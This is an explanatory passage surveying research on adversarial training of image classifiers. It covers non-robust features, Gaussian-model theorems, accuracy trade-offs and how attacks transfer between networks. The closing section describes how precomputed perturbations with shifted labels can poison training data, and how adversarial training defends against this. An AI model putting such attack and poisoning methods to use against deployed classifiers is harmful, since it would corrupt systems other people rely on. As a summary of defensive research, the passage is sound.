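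The earlier example of snowfields and night scenes shows why training on perturbed images discourages non-robust features. Suppose a classifier adds up two features, brightness and the faint chequerboard, and its loss is minus the score for the correct class. On clean images both features raise that score, so ordinary training increases the weight of each. An attacker with a limit of 8 levels can shift the chequerboard feature by 4 in either direction. If the feature's weight is 1, its contribution falls from 1 to −3. If the weight is −1, the contribution falls from −1 to −5. The best weight for the chequerboard is therefore zero. The same attacker can shift the brightness feature by only about 0.1, so brightness keeps almost all of its value. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training more generally as a way to stop a classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of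 features.

The procedure is slow because an attack with seven PGD steps adds seven gradient calculations to every weight update. *Defense That Attacks* uses a faster variant, free adversarial training, which obtains the gradients for the image and the weights from a single calculation. The program repeats each batch four times and carries the perturbation from each repeat to the next.

### How the boundary moves

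In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, each class is a bell-shaped cloud, and a classifier is vulnerable because it gives large weights to directions in which the data vary little (their Theorem 1). Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training does to this classifier under an L2 limit. It learns the same class means as before, but in place of the true covariance $\Sigma_*$ it learns

$$\Sigma_r = \frac12\Sigma_* + \frac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\frac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \frac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

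where $I$ is the identity matrix and λ depends on ε. Without an attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives back $\Sigma_*$. For small ε, 1/λ is of order √ε. The term $I/\lambda$ adds the same variance in every direction, so it matters most where the data vary least. The classifier behaves as if the fragile directions were noisier than they are.

Take two directions with variances 1 and 0.01, and let 1/λ be 0.1. The first variance becomes

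$$0.5 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.1+0.25} \approx 1.19,$$

and the second becomes

$$0.005 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.001+0.000025} \approx 0.137.$$

If the class means are equally far apart along both directions, the ordinary classifier gives the fragile direction 100 times the weight of the other. Adversarial training reduces this ratio to 1.19/0.137, or about 8.7.

In the earlier two-direction example, which has these same variances and class means at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), the ordinary weights are 1 and 10. The learned covariance changes them to 0.84 and 0.73.

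| | Ordinary classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a class mean to the boundary | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Deviation angle (tilt of the boundary) | 79° | 35° |
| Accuracy on clean points | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy under an L2 attack of length 0.2 | 50% | 79% |

Theorem 2 applies to a slightly relaxed version of the problem when ε is below some threshold. The relaxation becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. The table therefore illustrates the formula, not the results of a training run.

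*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives another, more general reason for caution by showing that such models can behave in ways that image classifiers do not. Hayes trained linear classifiers on Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction, using perturbations large enough to move each class far past the other. In one dimension, with class means at 1 and −1, training with ε = 20 still gave 84.06% accuracy on clean data, compared with a best possible 84.13%.

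This success is a quirk of gradient descent. Once ε exceeds the class mean μ, each step lowers a positive weight in proportion to ε − μ and raises a negative weight in proportion to ε + μ. The upward steps are longer, so the weight is positive most of the time, and in one dimension any positive weight gives the best classifier. In an example with μ = 1 and ε = 1.5, Hayes found that the weight was positive at five of every six steps. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 127/255, its accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing.

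Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, point out that in some Gaussian models, ordinary training already finds the boundary with the widest margin, the same one adversarial training finds. Those models therefore can't explain why ordinary image classifiers are so fragile. The ordinary classifier in Theorem 2 is fragile, so the theorem avoids this problem, but it probably predicts the direction of the change in real networks better than the size.

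### What happens inside the network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that ordinary training leaves small "dense mixtures" in the weights of hidden units. A unit may respond mainly to one pattern, but it is also faintly sensitive to a very large number of others. Adversarial training removes much of this mixture, a process they call feature purification. Their theory assumes sparse data, in which each image contains only a few of many possible patterns.

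Each image contains only a few of the possible patterns, so the mixture in a hidden unit's weights hardly matters on clean images, and ordinary training does little to remove it. Suppose there are 10,000 possible patterns, all perpendicular and of length 1, and an image contains 25 of them, each with a strength of +1 or −1. A hidden unit has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.02 on every other. If its own pattern is absent, the 25 that are present contribute about 0.02 × √25 = 0.1 in total, because their signs mostly cancel.

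An attacker can use all the patterns at once. The mixture has a length of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, so a perturbation of length 0.5 along it raises the unit's input by 1, as much as the unit's own pattern would if it appeared in full. This perturbation is a tenth as long as the image, which has a length of 5, and it changes the strength of each pattern by only 0.005. If purification reduces the mixture's weights to 0.002, the same attack raises the input by 0.1.

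In an example from Microsoft's summary of this research, a perturbation along such directions changes a network's answer from "panda" to "papillon dog". The perturbations looked like random noise, as expected when a change is spread over so many patterns.

A dense mixture is a feature of the data if the sign of each pattern's weight matches the sign of that pattern's correlation with the label. The mixture is then a sum of weak clues, like the one in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and other networks trained on similar data should learn it too. If the signs instead arose by chance in one training run, a perturbation along the mixture exploits a defect in that network and should not transfer. Purification would remove the mixture in either case.

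Li and Li argue that adversarial training changes which features the network learns. In their model, an image consists of many patches. A few strongly show the class's robust feature, such as an elephant's trunk. Most show a non-robust feature so faintly that they look like noise. An attacker can replace the faint feature with another class's, but can only weaken the strong one.

They proved that a small convolutional network with one hidden layer mainly learns the non-robust features under ordinary training, because the faint patches are so numerous. The network's activation function is cubic near zero, so early in training it learns a feature at a rate that depends on the sum of the cubed strengths. With 2 strong patches of strength 4 and 1,000 faint ones of strength 1, the sums are 128 and 1,000, so the network learns the faint feature faster. An attack with a limit of 1 reduces the strong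 patches to strength 3, which leaves a sum of 54, and removes the faint feature of the correct class. Under adversarial training, the network therefore learns the robust feature. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, agreed with these predictions.

The two accounts could both be true of a real network, since impurities in the units and competition between features can occur together. Each proof assumes data with the structure its explanation needs, so the proofs establish that the mechanisms are possible, but not how much each contributes when the data are photographs.

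### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually do worse on unperturbed images. In Mouton and colleagues' 2026 study of medical images, ordinary networks classified 88.55% of unperturbed tissue images correctly and adversarially trained ones 76.08%, a loss of about 12 points. Older results on photographs show similar losses. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 86.5% for one trained with an L2 limit of 0.5. For a smaller ResNet on a nine-class version of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 82.9%.

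*Defense That Attacks* (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on the full ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 2 levels out of 255. Clean accuracy ranged from 50.1% for a small vision transformer to 72.35% for the largest one. The ResNet-50 classified 60.6% of clean images correctly and 31.5% under a 20-step PGD attack at the training limit. At 5 levels it classified only 8.2% correctly, so little protection remained a short way beyond that limit. The figures cover only the adversarially trained versions, so they don't show how much clean accuracy was lost through adversarial training.

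Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images partly because the network gives up features that help on them. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this drop is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe other data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists, but only adversarial training finds it because ordinary losses lead to a fragile one.

Adversarial training also needs more examples to generalise well. Hayes cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, in a simple Gaussian model, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of input dimensions, while ordinary training needs only a constant number. He also cites work by Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) in which adversarial training reduced clean accuracy even though the best possible classifier was both accurate and robust. In such cases, more data should reduce the loss of accuracy.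 It's not clear how much of the accuracy lost on photographs could be recovered this way.

### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks, which resemble noise. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this in their Gaussian model, where the gradient points along the classifier's weights and is naturally compared with the line between the class means. Their Theorem 3 shows that adversarial training can reduce the largest possible angle between these two directions over all choices of the means. With the variances used above, that angle falls from 79 to about 53 degrees.

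*Defense That Attacks* compares robust and ordinary networks using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The method gradually brightens the picture from black to normal, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the pixel values. For a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few such pictures do not measure how large this difference is.

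Ilyas and colleagues argue that if an ordinary network uses patterns that mean nothing to people, a method that makes explanations of its decisions look sensible must be hiding some of what the network does. In their view, explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the network is trained differently.

### Small patterns inside larger ones

Springer and colleagues argue that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, which would mean that adversarial training does not simply keep one set of features and discard another. They suggest that these entangled features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which appears wherever the shape of a dog appears. A small perturbation can alter the texture while leaving the shape intact. They distinguish these features from ones that respond to unrelated artefacts of the dataset.

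To test this, they used perturbation learning to train networks that should rely on non-robust features. They then used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild the test images from a robust network's features, so that only robust features should remain useful. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, networks trained with random targets should score no better than guessing on the rebuilt images. Networks trained with fixed targets should do worse than guessing, because they learned to associate visible features with the wrong labels.

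| Perturbation learning | Guessing | Original test images | Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 10% | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 10% | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Nine-class ImageNet, random targets | 11.1% | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| Nine-class ImageNet, fixed targets | 11.1% | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

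Here ε is the L2 limit on the perturbations used to train the robust network that was then used to rebuild the images. The results for fixed targets are more convincing because leakage of visible features cannot raise them. They exceed random guessing by only 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10, but by more than 10 on the nine-class ImageNet.

The weak point is that the rebuilt images may not contain only robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that a network trained on such images still relied on non-robust features. However, the paper's preferred explanation is that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones, which is itself a form of entanglement.

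Robust and non-robust features need not correspond to separate things in a photograph. Springer and colleagues distinguish a pattern, which is information in the image, from a feature, which is a network's way of measuring that information. One network may detect a dog through fine texture and another through its outline, and only the first is easy to fool. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the perturbation size allowed, since a feature that withstands a perturbation of length 1/16 may fail at 1/2. These points don't undermine the experiments in which perturbations and visible content point to different classes, because an attacker can separate two features that always occur together in natural images.

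### Why slightly robust source networks work better

Springer and colleagues also trained a series of ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with increasing L2 limits on the training perturbations. They used each as a source network for attacks, with an L2 limit of 2, on ordinarily trained networks with other architectures. The attacks transferred best when the source had trained with a limit of about 1/16, which is a change of 0.3 of a level in each colour value if spread evenly over the image. Training with this small limit made targeted attacks that had largely failed fairly effective, and it slightly improved untargeted attacks. Attacks from sources trained with much larger limits transferred less well.

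They attribute this to slight robustness steering the source towards features that many networks share. In support of this, an ordinary network correctly classified 79.9% of test images rebuilt from the features of a source trained at 1/16, but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network. However, images rebuilt with an ordinary network also stay closer to their random starting pictures, which usually show a different class, and this may account for some of the gap.

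Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall by a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment, the two factors in the transfer bounds of *TRS*. To see why adversarial training makes a network smoother, suppose the loss is at a local minimum at a training image. The gradient there is zero, so the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by approximately

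$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where σ is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. Reducing the loss under attack therefore reduces the curvature. When the curvature is low, the gradient changes little as the image moves, and an attack is less likely to follow bumps in the loss that exist only in the source network.

However, Zhang and colleagues found that the source's gradients became less aligned with those of ordinary networks as the training limit grew. Smoothness improved rapidly at small limits and then levelled off, while alignment kept falling. A small limit therefore gives most of the gain in smoothness with little loss of alignment, and raising it further mainly reduces alignment. The table gives success rates for PGD attacks from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

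| Receiving network | Untargeted, ordinary source | Untargeted, adversarially trained source | Targeted, ordinary source | Targeted, adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 87.8% | 39.4% | 60.7% |
| VGG16 | 71.4% | 82.7% | 32.7% | 52.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.1% | 84.7% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 92.2% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

As in the earlier study, targeted attacks improved more than untargeted ones. The improvement was even larger on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the success rate of untargeted attacks against MobileNetV2 rose from 18.3% to 59.3%.

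Zhang and colleagues suspect that alignment falls because perturbed training images no longer follow the distribution of natural ones. Other changes to the training images had a similar effect. Strong mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, reduced untargeted success against the ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 31.3%. The best results came from methods that smooth the network without altering the images. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, untargeted success was 97.5%. Better transfer therefore does not require adversarial training. This favours the explanation based on smoothness and alignment, although sharpness-aware minimisation may also change which features a network learns.

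The two studies seem to disagree about alignment. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks have more in common with ordinary ones, while Zhang and colleagues measured less similar gradients. Both could be right, because gradient alignment compares networks at the clean image, whereas the method for rebuilding images can change them by any amount. A slightly robust network might be less aligned with other networks near the clean image but more aligned with them over the distance a transferred perturbation covers. Measuring alignment at every step of an attack would test this.

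*Defense That Attacks* extended the comparison to ImageNet in 2025. It used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as receiving networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack used integrated gradients and limited perturbations to 16 levels. The table gives the receiving networks' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

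| Source network | Adversarially trained receiving networks | Ordinary receiving networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Switching from ordinary to adversarially trained source networks lowered accuracy by 6 points in ordinary receiving networks and by 35 points in adversarially trained ones. Comparisons along a row are less reliable because the two groups of receiving networks probably started from different clean accuracies. The large drop among adversarially trained networks suggests that they share weaknesses. It appeared both between convolutional networks, where accuracy fell to 9.02%, and between vision transformers, where it fell to 11.95%.

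The researchers warn that widespread adversarial training could make networks easier to attack through one another. But they trained all their robust networks with a perturbation limit of 2 levels, while the attack's limit was 16. These networks were slightly robust by the standard of the earlier studies, which suggest that networks with much stronger adversarial training would lose their advantage as sources of attacks on ordinary networks.

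### When the perturbations are fixed before training

The benefits of adversarial training depend on recomputing the perturbations during training. Nakkiran pointed out that perturbations computed in advance can ruin a network's accuracy, even if they are small and every label is correct. He showed this without a new experiment, by renaming the classes in the fixed-target version of perturbation learning.

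In that experiment, each perturbed image had the label of the next class, such as "horse" for a frog, and the network trained on these images classified 43.7% of clean test images correctly. If every label in the training set is moved back by one class, each perturbed image regains its correct label. Training treats class names as arbitrary, so a second network trained with these labels is the same as the first except that its answers also move back by one class. For the 43.7% of test images that the first network classified correctly, the second gives the previous class, such as "frog" for a horse. The second network is correct on the 16.2% of test images for which the first gave the next class.

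An attacker could use this to poison training data, and the changes would be hard to notice because the L2 limit here was only 0.5. Nakkiran expected the method to extend to any rearrangement of the classes, such as swapping cats and dogs.

The poisoned set and the images in adversarial training both consist of slightly perturbed photographs with correct labels, but only in the poisoned set is the perturbation a reliable clue to the label. There, the pattern for "horse" always accompanies the label "frog", so a network can learn to predict the label from the pattern. In adversarial training, once the network starts to rely on a pattern, the next attack reverses it. In the snowfield example, a poisoner would add the night scenes' chequerboard to every snow picture and leave it there, and the network would learn that this chequerboard means snow. In adversarial training, the attacker would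 switch the pattern as soon as the network learned it.

Later poisoning studies, including *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that perturbations computed in advance can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images, and often work on architectures other than the one used to make them. They also found that adversarial training is a fairly effective defence. If the defender's perturbation limit ε is at least as large as the poisoner's, the original image lies within ε of the poisoned one. The worst loss within ε of the poisoned image is then at least as large as the loss on the original, so keeping the worst loss low also keeps the loss on the original low. The defender still loses some accuracy on clean images, as is usual with adversarial training.
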